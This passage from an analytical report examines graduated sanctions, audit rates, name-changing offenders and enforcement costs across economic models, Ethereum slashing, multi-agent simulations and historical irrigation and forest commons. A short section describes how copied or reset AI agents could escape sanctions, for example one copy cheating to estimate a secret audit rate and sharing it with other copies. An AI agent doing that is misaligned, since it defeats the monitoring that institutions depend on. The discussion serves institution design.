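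Closer monitoring can also replace a heavier penalty. Dana argued that repeat offenders are easier to detect, so the standard theory should favour lower penalties for them. In Harrington's scheme, for example, inspectors visit known offenders more often, and a smaller penalty is enough to deter someone who is more likely to be caught. But other economists argue that offenders learn from experience how to avoid detection. Either may be true of a household caught breaking a rule once, since monitors know to check it and it has learned what they look for.

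Miceli's own model justifies rising penalties by the cost of punishing. Some offenders can be deterred and others cannot, and the institution cannot tell them apart. A high first penalty stops everyone who can be deterred, but the institution must then pay to punish all the others heavily. In a rising scheme, the first offence goes unpunished and the second carries a penalty high enough to stop everyone who can be deterred. The rising scheme costs less than a single heavy first penalty if

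D · h < (1 − D) · K

where D is the share of people who can be deterred, h is the harm of one offence and K is the cost of imposing the penalty that deters them. If 90% can be deterred, each punishment must cost the institution more than nine times the harm of an offence. A fine that a program deducts from a balance would rarely cost that much, though excluding a valuable contributor might.

### The first offence as a free one

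In Miceli's rising scheme, everyone commits the first offence because it goes unpunished. In the grid, a member who cheats until its first finding and then complies forever gains 10 units on average if that finding brings only a warning. With two warnings, it gains 20. Afterwards, it still faces a small risk of exclusion through a false alarm, and this risk lowers a patient member's payoff by about 1.7 units.

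The threat of a heavier second penalty does little to prevent this, because a member who has been warned can avoid that penalty by complying, apart from rare false alarms. A fine for the second finding would have to be about 120 units to give a patient member a reason to keep its record clean, but the most the member can lose by exclusion is 19. Only members who expect to need the lightly punished first offence later, like the farmers facing drought, have a stronger reason to save it.

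A light first penalty can deter cheating if the institution checks often enough. With the cheap check, the penalty needed is 10.7 when the grid checks each member in 10% of rounds, 2 when it checks in 53%, and 1.07 when it checks in every round. Frequent checks are practical where members can easily watch one another, as neighbours on an irrigation canal often can. The heavier penalties further up the scale are then needed only for members who gain unusually much by cheating. Where checking takes a lot of effort, a small first penalty is a concession to honest members who have been unlucky, but cheats can also benefit from it, and can do so repeatedly if they can leave and return under a new name with a clean record.

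## Members who leave and return under a new name

A rising scale of sanctions works only if the institution knows who has offended before. In an open institution, a member with two findings on its record can leave and join again under another name with a clean record. If members can easily take a new name and newcomers get full membership at once, a member can do this after every offence and only ever face the sanction for a first one.

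Suppose the pool of ten audits each member in 10% of rounds. The pool charges 1 unit for a first finding and 8 for a second, and excludes the member at the third. One member can return under a new name for 2 units. This member withholds every round and pays the 1 unit at its first finding. At the second, it leaves instead of paying 8 and returns under a new name. It pays an average of 1.5 units per finding, or 0.15 a round, and gains 0.8 a round by withholding. Raising the second penalty from 8 to 800 would change nothing, because the member will not pay a penalty larger than the 2 units it takes to return.

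The largest penalty the pool can enforce is therefore what a member loses by starting again under a new name, and it determines how often the pool must audit. The table assumes that the pool imposes this penalty from the first finding. A scale that starts with a lower penalty needs more audits.

| Cost of starting again | Lowest audit rate that deters | Audit cost per member per round |
|---|---|---|
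| 0 | None | – |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.05 |

### Why newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation can survive when players can change names freely. In their model, a share α of a large population leaves each round and newcomers take their places. Players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name at any time.

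With permanent names, players could refuse to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. If players can change names freely, an offender can return looking like a newcomer. Grim trigger, where any offence ends cooperation for good, would not help, because a single malicious player or accident would set it off. Players could distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, but in a large population somebody errs in almost every round, so newcomers would almost always face distrust.

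The arrangement that survives mistakes is for newcomers to pay dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. Anyone who cheats outside this arrangement gains 1, but has to return as a newcomer if it is still playing in the next round, which has probability 1 − α. If it then meets an established player, dues reduce its payoff by 2, from 1 to −1. If it meets another newcomer, it misses the chance to collect dues itself, which would have been worth 1. When dues apply in a share q of rounds, cheating does not pay if

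(1 − α) · q · (2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, dues must apply in about 59% of rounds. Each time an established player collects them, the pair gets 1 between them instead of 2. The average payoff per round is then

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. Dues use up about 5% of the gains from cooperation when a tenth of players leave each round, 1% when a fiftieth leave and 11% when a fifth leave.

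Established players must be better off than newcomers by enough that nobody wants to cheat and return as a newcomer under a new name. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to let established players take from newcomers, because part of what the newcomers lose goes to someone else. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, as long as fewer than 30% leave each round.

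Honest newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. In Friedman and Resnick's example of online trading in Magic cards, a trader without a reputation has to send a card first and hope the other trader reciprocates. In Alechina and colleagues' token scheme, newcomers also started with nothing.

### What each remedy gives up

An institution can make returning under a new name less attractive in several ways. These differ in whom they burden and in whether they deter misconduct by a member who is about to leave for good.

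| Remedy | Deters a member about to leave? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | No | Honest members who are poor or plan a short stay |
| Probation | No | Several rounds of a newcomer's benefits |
| Deposit | Yes | Use of the resources held, and protection from a false finding |
| One lasting identity per person | Only if it may want to return | Some privacy, and the chance of a fresh start |
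| Shared records | Only if it will join another institution that uses them | Separation between a member's activities |

To deter cheating with a 10% audit rate, the pool of ten needs members to lose 8 units if they start again under a new name. It could make newcomers wait eight rounds, during which they have 1 unit a round instead of 2, or make them contribute for four rounds without receiving a share. A newcomer has 8 units after eight rounds either way, but in the second case the other members also receive 8 extra units. Friedman and Resnick likewise found that slow starts waste more than dues that go to established members.

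However, a newcomer can also withhold during probation. With a 10% chance of an audit each round, one that withholds in all four rounds pays no dues and escapes detection about two times in three. To catch this reliably, the pool would have to audit newcomers every round, which takes 2 units for each of them, whereas waiting needs no audits.

An entry fee avoids this problem, and if the pool shares the fees among its members, nothing is lost overall. But the shared fees may tempt members to stay just to collect them, and the fee excludes people. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money is worth a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones. A fee must be at least 100 to outweigh a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating, but a poor player expects to gain only about 10 from membership.

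A deposit is a fee that honest members get back. If the pool holds 8 units from each member until it has had time to audit that member's last round, the deposit can deter even someone who is leaving. But somebody must have the authority to declare a deposit forfeit, which Friedman and Resnick thought was a disadvantage on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities.

Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which let people keep their real names secret but give each person only one pseudonym. They compare the method to sealing a new pseudonym in an envelope lined with carbon paper and signing the outside with one's real name. An intermediary checks that the applicant has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym. Other members can then verify that the pseudonym is the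 holder's only one, but even the intermediary does not know whose it is. Players can still use ordinary pseudonyms, but nobody cooperates with those who do, so in equilibrium nobody uses them. A cheat could still borrow other people's identities to obtain more pseudonyms, though Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend theirs.

Such an identifier covers what they call an arena, which might be a single kind of auction on eBay or every auction site on the internet. A wider arena deters more misconduct. In an earlier example, a pool had to audit a patient member in 21% of rounds because the member could move to another pool. If the two pools shared their records, an audit rate of 4% would be enough. But shared records also spread mistakes. With the cheap check, 39% of honest members of one pool had at least one false finding after 100 rounds. For honest members who each belong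 to five pools that share records, the figure would be 92%. People may also have good reasons to keep their activities separate. For example, a member of an Alcoholics Anonymous support group may not want that membership linked to their comments on other sites.

### Ethereum's penalties

On the Ethereum blockchain, validators propose blocks of transactions and vote on them. The network identifies a validator only by a cryptographic key, and anyone can create as many keys as they like. But each validator needs a deposit of at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the network can take part or all of it.

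The losses depend on the offence. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, Ethereum's official guide, a validator that misses a vote is fined the amount it would have earned for two of the vote's three parts. A validator that fails to propose a block only misses the reward. Signing contradictory messages, such as votes for two versions of the same block, is far more serious. Anyone can prove this offence by presenting the two signatures. The network then "slashes" the validator, taking part of its deposit and removing it over 36 days, during which it continues to incur penalties for absence.

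On day 18 the network also takes a correlation penalty, which depends on how many others it slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence:

correlation penalty = min(B, 3 · S · B / T)

where B is the validator's own stake, S the total stake of all validators slashed in that period and T the total stake in the network. For a validator with 32 ETH, the scale looks like this:

| What the validator did | What it loses |
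|---|---|
| Stayed offline for a day | About 0.002 ETH |
| Signed contradictory messages, in an isolated case | 0.0078125 ETH at once, then about 0.08 ETH over 36 days |
| The same, when validators holding 1% of the stake did so | A further 0.96 ETH |
| The same, when validators holding a third or more did so | All 32 ETH |

The two approximate figures assume 500,000 validators and shrink as the total stake grows. The immediate loss of 1/4,096 of the stake comes from Ethereum's *Electra* specification. It used to be much larger. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists it as 0.25 ETH at first, then 0.5 and then 1, before Electra cut it. *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's Ethereum guide eth2book, suggests why a low figure makes sense. As far as Edgington could determine, all but one of the slashings so far happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to stay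 online more reliably. He had argued for removing the initial penalty.

The penalty does not increase with a validator's past offences. The network removes a validator at its first provable offence and never lets the same key become active again, but the owner can deposit the remaining stake under a new key. Starting again after an isolated offence costs about 0.3% of the stake, plus the rewards missed while waiting. This small loss can be enough to deter offences because the two signatures make detection almost certain. In the energy grid, a household that withholds leaves no such proof, so the deposit would have to be much larger relative to the gain.

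Splitting a stake among many names does not avoid the correlation penalty, because the penalty depends on the amount of stake, not the number of validators. If one owner's thousand validators all sign contradictory messages, each loses the same share of its stake as a single validator holding the full amount would. The penalty becomes serious only for very large groups. In September 2025 Ethereum slashed 40 validators in one day, and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that most were linked to one operator, Ankr. In a network of a million equal validators, 40 offenders would each lose only an extra 0.004 ETH.

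Validators also lose more when many are absent at once. The network needs votes from two thirds of the stake to make blocks final. If it fails to get them for more than four voting periods (about 26 minutes), it gradually drains the stakes of the absent validators until those still voting hold two thirds again.

In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed applying the same idea to ordinary missed votes, so that the penalty rises when many validators miss at once. An operator with many names would then pay more for its failures. He found that validators with the same known operator missed votes together 14.9 million times, compared with 8.4 million in groups of unrelated validators with similar failure rates. One reply to the post warned that validators in Africa and Latin America already miss votes regularly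 and might be penalized for failing together. They would be in much the same position as the households with shaded roofs.

### Agents that can be copied or reset

People usually remember penalties, but a software agent may not, because its operator can erase its memory between tasks or restart it from an earlier state. An agent with no memory of a penalty has no reason to avoid another. An operator can also run many copies of the same agent. Excluding one leaves the others in the pool, and one copy can cheat to estimate a secret audit rate, then report it to copies with clean records. In these cases, sanctions can deter only if they affect the operator.

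Containment, which limits the damage an agent can do, works regardless of what the agent remembers. Under the earlier rule, which excludes a member at the first finding, a program that always withholds stays for 12.5 rounds on average, and the other nine members together lose 1.8 per round. If a new copy can join at once, exclusion achieves nothing. If newcomers must wait 50 rounds, a cheating copy is present a fifth of the time, and the average loss falls to 0.36 per round. But honest newcomers must wait too, and an operator that can register several copies can have the next one already waiting.

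Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules for a shared knowledge base that AI agents write and review, with sanctions designed both to deter misconduct and to contain damage. The sanctions start with warnings, then limit how often an agent may act, then suspend its privileges, and finally ban it. The software enforces them as access controls, so they hold even if the agent has forgotten them. Agents and operators can look up their current status, and at higher levels the system notifies the operator. The sanctions deter only if the agent remembers them or its operator pays attention.

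Johnson also distinguishes faulty agents from hostile ones. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour bad contributions suggest intent. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight but its offence count does not rise. If nobody repairs it in time, it moves to the ordinary scale of sanctions.

Newcomers have the lowest voting weight, and their contributions go into a separate queue for closer scrutiny. This limits the influence of each new identity, but Johnson concedes that an attacker could create enough of them to outweigh trusted members. He therefore recommends registration costs for operators and limits on the creation of identities.

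Evidence for these sanctions is still missing. Johnson simulated 100 agents for 500 rounds, 30 times in each of two scenarios, and reports that no agent broke enough rules to be sanctioned. Removing the sanctions gave identical results. Either lower voting weights had already made the bad agents harmless, or the thresholds were too lenient. Johnson also lists 3.3% and 6.8% of honest or broken agents as wrongly sanctioned, which contradicts the statement that no sanctions occurred.

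### Identifiers for AI agents

Several recent proposals would give AI agents lasting IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests IDs that would help investigators reconstruct an incident and let others restrict the agent causing harm. The access tokens that many websites use cannot link an agent's activity across services or connect an agent to the agent that created it. But attackers could steal IDs, and a service that also deals with ordinary software may find it hard to require them.

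*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which ensures without a central registry that no two agents share one. This doesn't stop an operator from generating a second identifier for the same agent, so by itself it produces the cheap pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick studied. The proposal also builds up a profile of each agent across different settings. A good profile gives an agent something to lose, but members still have as much reason to distrust a newcomer without one.

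It is also unclear what an identifier should refer to. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether to count models, running copies or groups of agents with the same goals. If each running copy had its own identifier, an operator could escape a bad record by starting another copy. If each model had a single identifier, everyone who used the model would share the blame for one user's cheating. *AICID* (2026), a scheme for AI systems that contribute to scientific research, records the model, its version and a linked human operator under a permanent identifier. Without a record of the version, an operator could keep a trusted name and replace the model behind it.

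Other proposals make a person or company answerable for an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a register that links each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. The European Union already requires registration for certain high-risk AI systems, but this requirement probably doesn't cover most agents. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has established who is liable when an autonomous agent exceeds its instructions. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

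If the pool kept one record for each operator, copies and resets would no longer clear it. But an operator with ten honest agents would receive its third false finding after 60 rounds on average, compared with 600 for an operator with one. The pool would therefore have to judge operators by their rate of findings per agent, just as Rubinstein's rule is based on a person's rate of offences. Because a legal person can be a company, an operator with a bad record could still start again by setting up a new company.

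## Simulated institutions with and without monitoring and sanctions

The examples so far have mostly taken one measure at a time, in a pool that never runs out. A simulation can combine monitoring, sanctions and appeals in a pool that can run out. Pitt and colleagues built one in 2012 to test their software version of Ostrom's principles, and ran each variant of the institution 100 times.

### A pool that can run out

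The pool holds at most 10,000 units and starts full. It has 100 members, and another 20 outsiders can draw on it but have no right to. Members each ask for about 50 units in nine steps out of ten, so together they ask for roughly 4,500 units a step. The refill changes every 50 steps. It is at most 3,500 units a step in lean periods, at most 4,500 in moderate ones, and more in good ones. An institution lasts until the pool runs out, no members are left, or 500 steps have passed.

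In each step the head either serves members in a queue, giving each what it asked for until nothing is left, or rations the pool in equal shares. Members vote on the method, usually choosing the queue when the pool is more than three-quarters full and rationing otherwise.

In some experiments, half of the members cheat by taking up to 20% more than their allocation. In some, 5% of members also accidentally take more or less than they intended. In every experiment, half of the outsiders take resources without permission.

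The monitor checks either 10% or 1% of members in each step, and each check takes 50 units from the pool. With all 100 members present, the higher rate uses 500 units a step. This is slightly more than the 450 or so units that fifty cheats together gain in a step if each takes 20% too much.

The institution suspends a member for five steps after a first offence, ten after a second and 15 after a third, and then excludes the member. Suspended members cannot ask for anything. After a suspension, a member may decide to comply more in future. An excluded member can never rejoin, so the simulation does not cover cheats who return under a new name.

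### One offence, from report to appeal

Suppose the head has set a ration of 40 units, and a member asks for 50, receives 40 and takes 50. The table shows step by step how Pitt and colleagues' rules apply to this offence.

| Event | What the rules require | Offence count | Sanction level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member asks for 50 | It has not yet asked in this step, and its sanction level is 0 | 0 | 0 |
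| The head allocates 40 | The member asked for more than the ration, so it gets the ration | 0 | 0 |
| The member takes 50 | Nothing, because this is a physical act | 0 | 0 |
| The monitor reports 50 | The reported amount is larger than the allocation | 1 | 0 |
| The head imposes level 1 | The level equals the offence count | 1 | 1 |
| The member appeals | It is a member, and its sanction level is 1 | 1 | 1 |
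| The head upholds the appeal | The member has appealed | 0 | 0 |

The count goes up as soon as the monitor reports, before anyone hears the member's side. The head has the power to impose a sanction but no duty to do so.

The rules do not specify when an appeal should succeed. In the simulation, the head upholds an appeal if the monitor has not reported the member in the previous 30 steps. This separates cheats from honest members quite well when checks are frequent. If accidents happen at random, half of them lead a member to take too much, and 10% of members are checked in each step, an honest member has a 0.25% chance of being reported in each step. About 93% of its reports would then come after 30 steps without a report, compared with about 4% for a member that takes too much in every step. But every member's first report meets the condition, so a cheat can always have its first reported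 offence excused.

### What monitoring and sanctions added

Pitt and colleagues measured welfare as the total number of units that agents took from the pool over the institution's life, leaving out the resources it used for monitoring. Agents could have taken at most about 2.002 million units in 500 steps.

| Members | Monitoring and sanctions | Welfare, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | None | 1,987 |
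| | Checks on 1%, exclusion at the first report | 1,829 |
| | Checks on 10%, exclusion at the first report | 405 |
| Half cheat, no accidents | None | 606 |
| | Checks on 1%, exclusion at the first report | 734 |
| | Checks on 10%, exclusion at the first report | 1,306 |
| Half cheat, with accidents | None | 764 |
| | Monitoring, exclusion at the first report | 1,000 |
| | Monitoring, graduated sanctions | 1,537 |
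| | Monitoring, graduated sanctions and appeals | 1,581 |

These totals mostly reflect how long the pool lasted. Members who draw 4,500 units a step take 630,000 in 140 steps, and most unmonitored pools with cheats ran out by about then. Accidents seem to raise the total in such pools, from 606,000 to 764,000 units. Every such pool without accidents had run out by step 160, but a fifth of those with accidents lasted a little beyond step 300. An extra 160 steps for a fifth of the pools would add about 144,000 units, which is most of the difference.

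Monitoring also affected honest members mainly by causing pools to fail. Heavy monitoring could use at most 250,000 units over a full run, but it reduced welfare by nearly 1.6 million because every pool ran out before step 150. Light monitoring could use at most 25,000 units and reduced welfare by 157,000 because a few pools failed. In the published algorithm, the head can allocate the entire pool before the units for monitoring are deducted. An institution that set those units aside first might have survived.

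With half of the members cheating, heavy monitoring more than doubled welfare. Only 30% of the pools failed, all before step 175, and the monitor caught about twice as many cheats as under light monitoring. Light monitoring only postponed failure. Almost 95% of the pools failed before step 175, and the rest failed by step 410.

Suppose an institution doesn't know whether all its members are honest or half of them cheat, and there are no accidents. If it puts the chance of cheats below about 55%, it does best on average with no monitoring. Light monitoring is best between about 55% and 71%, and heavy monitoring is best above that. These figures assume that the institution excludes members the first time they are reported, as it did in those experiments.

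Graduated sanctions brought the largest gain in the experiments with accidents. When the institution excluded members at the first report, it lost far more members than the 50 cheats, and the pool stayed nearly full because few members were left to use it. By the same estimate as before, about 71% of honest members would have at least one accidental offence reported within 500 steps, but only about 4% would have at least four. With graduated sanctions, no pool ran out, and cheats who had served a suspension could stay and behave better.

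Appeals added another 3%. More members stayed, but a few pools failed early. Some cheats won their appeals, which affected how readily they changed their behaviour.

### Are the principles necessary and sufficient?

Pitt and colleagues concluded that Ostrom's principles are necessary and sufficient for enduring electronic institutions. They tested the principles by adding them one after another, in Ostrom's order. To show that each principle is necessary, they would have had to remove it while keeping the others. With the first principle always in force, the other five allow 32 combinations, of which they tested six. None of their experiments had, for example, graduated sanctions without voting or appeals without graduated sanctions.

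Some of their results suggest that not all of Ostrom's principles are necessary. Honest members needed no monitoring, and pools with graduated sanctions lasted without appeals. The case for her third principle, collective choice, looks stronger. Welfare among honest members was 1,993 when they voted on the allocation method, compared with 780 when an outside official chose it. But the official applied the same voting rule only once every 50 steps, while members voted in every step, so the gain may have come from reacting faster to a falling pool, regardless of who made the decision.

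Whether the principles are enough depends on the settings. Monitoring saved some pools and emptied others, depending on how often the monitor checked and how many members cheated. Pitt and colleagues chose refill rates that avoided constant plenty and permanent crisis, so the results do not cover those conditions. They acknowledge that no single monitoring rate suits every population, and that an institution would need a way to learn what kind of members it has.

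The simulation also starts with a head, a gatekeeper and a monitor, none of whom can refuse the work. It therefore assumes that members will put effort into maintaining their institution, whereas Powers, Ekárt and Lewis ask in *Modelling Enduring Institutions* when they will do so.

The monitor in the simulation never makes a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the honest members it checked, as the cheap check does, an honest member would have a 0.5% chance of a false finding in each step at the 10% checking rate. Within 500 steps, about 92% of honest members would have at least one false finding and about 24% would have four or more, which is enough for exclusion even under graduated sanctions. Appeals would matter much more than they do in the simulation, because about 86% of these findings would follow 30 clean steps. Appeals would not help a member whom the check wrongly flags every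 time.

Finally, the agents follow a program and do not look for weaknesses in the rules. A member that knew how appeals worked could cheat until the monitor reported it, win the appeal, behave for 30 steps and start again. If the monitor checked 10% of members, this member would cheat for about 10 steps out of every 40 and never serve a suspension. If the monitor checked 1%, it could cheat for about 100 steps out of every 130. Pitt and colleagues' results therefore support graduated sanctions for members who make mistakes and respond to punishment, but don't show how the institution would fare against members who exploit its rules.

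### A monitoring rate that adjusts itself

An institution could adjust its monitoring rate in response to events. Pitt and Schaumeier tried this in 2012, in their version of the public good game where members supply the pool themselves. As Pitt and colleagues describe it, a member who could not collect its full allocation reported a violation, and the head could then increase the number of checks per round. After a set number of rounds without a report, the head could reduce it.

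The monitoring rate needed a ceiling because frequent cheating otherwise raised it until monitoring used the whole pool and left nothing to allocate. Suppose 50 members together contribute 25 units a round, each check uses 0.5 units, and the head adds one check after every round with a reported violation. If some member cheats in every round, there is no quiet spell to bring the rate down, and after 50 rounds the checks use all 25 units. A ceiling of ten checks would limit monitoring to 5 units a round, a fifth of the pool.

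The best ceiling and the best sanctions both depended on how many members cheated. Pitt and colleagues report that tolerating a low level of cheating would sometimes have been better than monitoring heavily, and that stronger sanctions were not necessarily better for a mostly honest group. They conclude that excessive monitoring and over-strict sanctions can wreck an institution as easily as cheating can. An institution with an adjustable rate does not have to choose the rate itself, but it still has to choose a ceiling without knowing how many members will cheat.

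The rate also responds only to cheating that leaves someone short, so withheld contributions never raise it. The simulated agents withheld contributions with a fixed probability, so the experiment could not show whether strategic members would wait for a quiet period to lower the rate before cheating.

### How many enforcers a network needs

Balke, De Vos and Padget (2013), in *Evaluating the Cost of Enforcement by Agent-based Simulation*, looked for the best number of monitors in a network of mobile phones. People near one another who want the same file can each download part of it over the mobile network and exchange the parts over a local wireless link, which uses about a twenty-fifth of the energy per bit. A phone can save battery by collecting the others' parts without sending its own, but this leaves the others worse off.

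They simulated 400 users and added between 0% and 5% as many enforcement agents. These agents joined groups when asked, always sent their part, and reported partners who did not. The fine ranged from one to ten times what a user gained by cheating. They ran each combination 50 times and compared the phones' energy use with what it would have been if everyone had downloaded everything alone.

Without enforcers, the phones used about 78% as much energy as they would have used separately. Enforcers reduced this figure at every level of fine, and it was lowest when they made up about 3% of users. It rose again at 4% and 5%, because the extra enforcers used more energy than they saved.

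Balke and colleagues give two reasons. Several enforcers may see the same offence, which the network can punish only once, and successful enforcement leaves fewer offences to find. The second looks stronger, because they also report that two enforcers very rarely observed the same exchange.

Heavier fines reduced energy use too, but each increase saved less than the one before. The fines were messages that drained the offender's battery, and Balke and colleagues left that energy out of their comparison, so heavy fines appear less wasteful than they were for the users. The enforcers also had no choice about whether to work, so they could not respond to heavier fines by checking less, as inspectors do in Tsebelis's inspection game.

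The simulation assumed that enforcers were honest, and false accusations, which happened when phones moved out of range, affected only 7 users in 100,000. But enforcers might need to be paid to be honest. If each received a free phone contract worth €15 a month, an operator with T-Mobile's 35.4 million European customers would give up about €15.9 million a month to employ 3% of them as enforcers. Balke and colleagues considered this price rather high and suggested using fewer enforcers or paying them less. The number of enforcers that saves the most energy may therefore be too expensive for the operator.

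### When suspension weakens the group

A suspension usually protects the pool from the offender, but it can also deprive the group of that member's help. In *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues studied this problem with a survival game. Ninety agents, split equally into selfless, collective and selfish types, must climb through 60 levels of a pit and defeat an enemy on each level that is stronger than the last. In each round of battle, an agent can attack, defend the group, or cower to regain its strength while others fight.

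After each victory the survivors share out swords, shields and potions, which are the common pool. An elected chair allocates them and runs votes on rules about who must fight. An agent that breaks the rules can lose access to the pool for a number of levels. Suspension stops the agent from taking weapons it will not use. But without new equipment it becomes weaker, and if it cowers to recover it may break the rules again. If the chair suspends too many agents, the group cannot defeat the next enemy.

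Blackledge and colleagues compared three kinds of suspension, with 30 runs for each length:

- Fixed suspensions have the same length for every offence.
- Dynamic suspensions grow or shrink by one level according to the offender's health, so that weak agents return sooner.
- Graduated suspensions grow by one level with each repeated offence, up to a maximum.

Fixed suspensions worked best when they lasted four levels. Groups did about equally badly with no suspension, because agents who cowered wasted the equipment, and with suspensions of seven or more levels, because too few agents had any equipment. If a newly elected chair could cancel earlier suspensions, the best length fell to two levels, and long suspensions did less harm because a change of chair often cut them short. Dynamic suspensions did better than fixed ones on average and helped most when the initial length was too short.

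Graduated suspensions became more effective as the maximum rose to five levels, then stayed about as effective up to ten. At the best length, all three kinds of suspension worked equally well. The advantage of the graduated scale is therefore that a group can set the maximum too high without much harm, which is useful when it cannot run the game many times to find the best length. Blackledge and colleagues' results support only this advantage, not their broader claim that graduated sanctions are the optimal strategy. Dynamic suspensions did better when suspensions were too short.

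The plateau arises partly because suspensions lengthen by one level at a time. An agent must serve suspensions of one, two, three and four levels, ten in all, before it can receive one of five, and must serve 45 levels of a 60-level game before it can receive one of ten. Raising the maximum from five to ten therefore changes little, because hardly any agent would reach the longer suspensions. A fixed ten-level suspension, by contrast, applies from the first offence.

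Someone must still choose how long the first suspension lasts and how quickly later ones grow. Blackledge and colleagues tested only a scale that started at one level and rose by one. They also assumed that the agents' gossip, which shaped reputations and the chair's decisions, was always true. A group whose members spread false reports might suspend its best fighters, and a short first suspension would limit the damage only until the reports accumulated.

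## Tests with people, in the field and in the laboratory

Simulated agents respond to a fine in whatever way their programmers chose. Evidence about people comes from villages that have fined their members for centuries and from laboratory games that last an hour or two. In a village, it is hard to separate the effect of fines from everything else neighbours know about and do to one another. Laboratory games can isolate the effect of fines, but the players are strangers and the sums of money are small.

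### Water turns in eastern Spain

The River Turia feeds eight canals near Valencia that water about 16,000 hectares of small farms. Farmers on two of the canals wrote down their rules in 1435, and their successors still govern themselves. In an ordinary dry season, the farmers along each canal take water in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes as much as he needs, provided he wastes none. If he is not ready, he waits for the next round.

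With this order, monitoring takes almost no extra effort. A farmer whose turn is near is already working close to the canal, where he can see what the farmer ahead of him is doing. He also has a reason to object, since his own water comes later if someone else takes too much. The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals, and they watch the ditch-riders too. The farmers on each canal elect one of themselves as syndic, or manager, to supervise the ditch-riders. Ostrom notes that the syndic can lose his job if the ditch-riders share out the water unfairly.

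Anyone can challenge a farmer, a ditch-rider or a syndic before the Tribunal de las Aguas, a court of syndics that meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral. It has no lawyers and decides on the spot. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision, whereas in Pitt and colleagues' software the head judges appeals against its own sanctions.

The recorded infraction rates come from nearby Castellón, which had a very similar system. Its books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive, and the historian Thomas Glick counted 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. About 42% of the fines were for trying to get water illegally, and most of the others were for damage such as flooding a road. Two thirds of the people fined in a year appear in the book only once.

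Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The books record about 200 thefts a year, a rate of 0.8%. The guards must have missed some, but even if they missed three out of four, the rate would have been only 3.2%.

The rules allowed large fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. The amount depended on the seriousness of the offence, on economic conditions and probably on what the offender could afford. The accuser received a third of the fine and the syndic two thirds. Farmers brought a third of the cases. Their share of such small fines can hardly explain this, so they probably acted because they had lost water themselves.

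Donna and Espín-Sánchez made the same calculation for Mula, the town whose tribunal fined drought-stricken farmers lightly for a first theft.

| | Castellón, 1443 and 1486 | Mula, 1851–1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | About 1,000 | About 500 |
| Chances to steal, per year | 25,000 | 26,000 |
| Recorded cases, per year | About 200 fines for theft | About 2 convictions |
| Recorded rate | 0.8% | 0.008% |
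| Usual fine | A few pennies | 5 pesetas, about a day's wage |
| Repeat offenders | No large fines | About 15 pesetas more for the same offence |

Castellón is one of the best-known examples of graduated sanctions, but its fines rose with the seriousness of the offence and apparently not with the offender's record. Some people stole several times in one year without ever receiving a large fine. Mula punished repeat offenders more heavily, and its recorded theft rate was a hundred times lower. These records do not show that Mula's rising scale caused the difference, because they are four centuries apart and Mula sold its water at auction while Castellón shared it out in turns. Both calculations also overstate the chances to steal, because a farmer can take water only while it is flowing past his own land. A low recorded rate can mean little monitoring rather than few thefts.

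### Closed mountains in Japan

The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, that held forests and mountain meadows in common and used them for timber, thatch, fodder and firewood. In Ostrom's account of her work, the village headman set the date on which people could begin to harvest each plant, and the mountain stayed closed until then. A monitor could therefore tell that anyone on a closed mountain was breaking the rules, without measuring what they had taken.

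Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled every day on horseback in pairs. In some villages this was one of the most respected jobs a young man could have, while in others all the eligible men took turns. One village had no detectives and let anyone report a violation.

The penalties rose in steps. For an occasional offence, a detective could demand cash and sake and keep them for himself. The offender also lost the harvest and had to pay the village a fine to get his tools and horses back. Fines ranged from very low to very high. Under the written codes, the fine depended on the offender's past behaviour, and it was smaller for someone who made amends quickly. In the gravest cases, a village could shun or banish a household, and occasionally did.

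Compliance was very high, although Ostrom gives no rate. Detectives expected the most trespassing just before a harvest opened, and collected plenty of sake from trespassers then. One retired detective recalled finding thirty people on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They needed poles for their vegetable trellises and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village had them pay their fine as a donation to its school.

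The villages also dealt with under-contribution. Every household owed work on the commons, such as cutting firebreaks and watching over the annual burning of the meadows. The villages kept accounts of who had done what, and punished households that stayed away without a good excuse. Good excuses included illness, a family tragedy or having no able-bodied adult to spare. Compliance was easy to check because others could see the work being done, and neighbours would know if someone was ill. A rule that each household give everything it could spare, like the one in Pitt and colleagues' game, would have been much harder to enforce.

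### Seventy-seven cases

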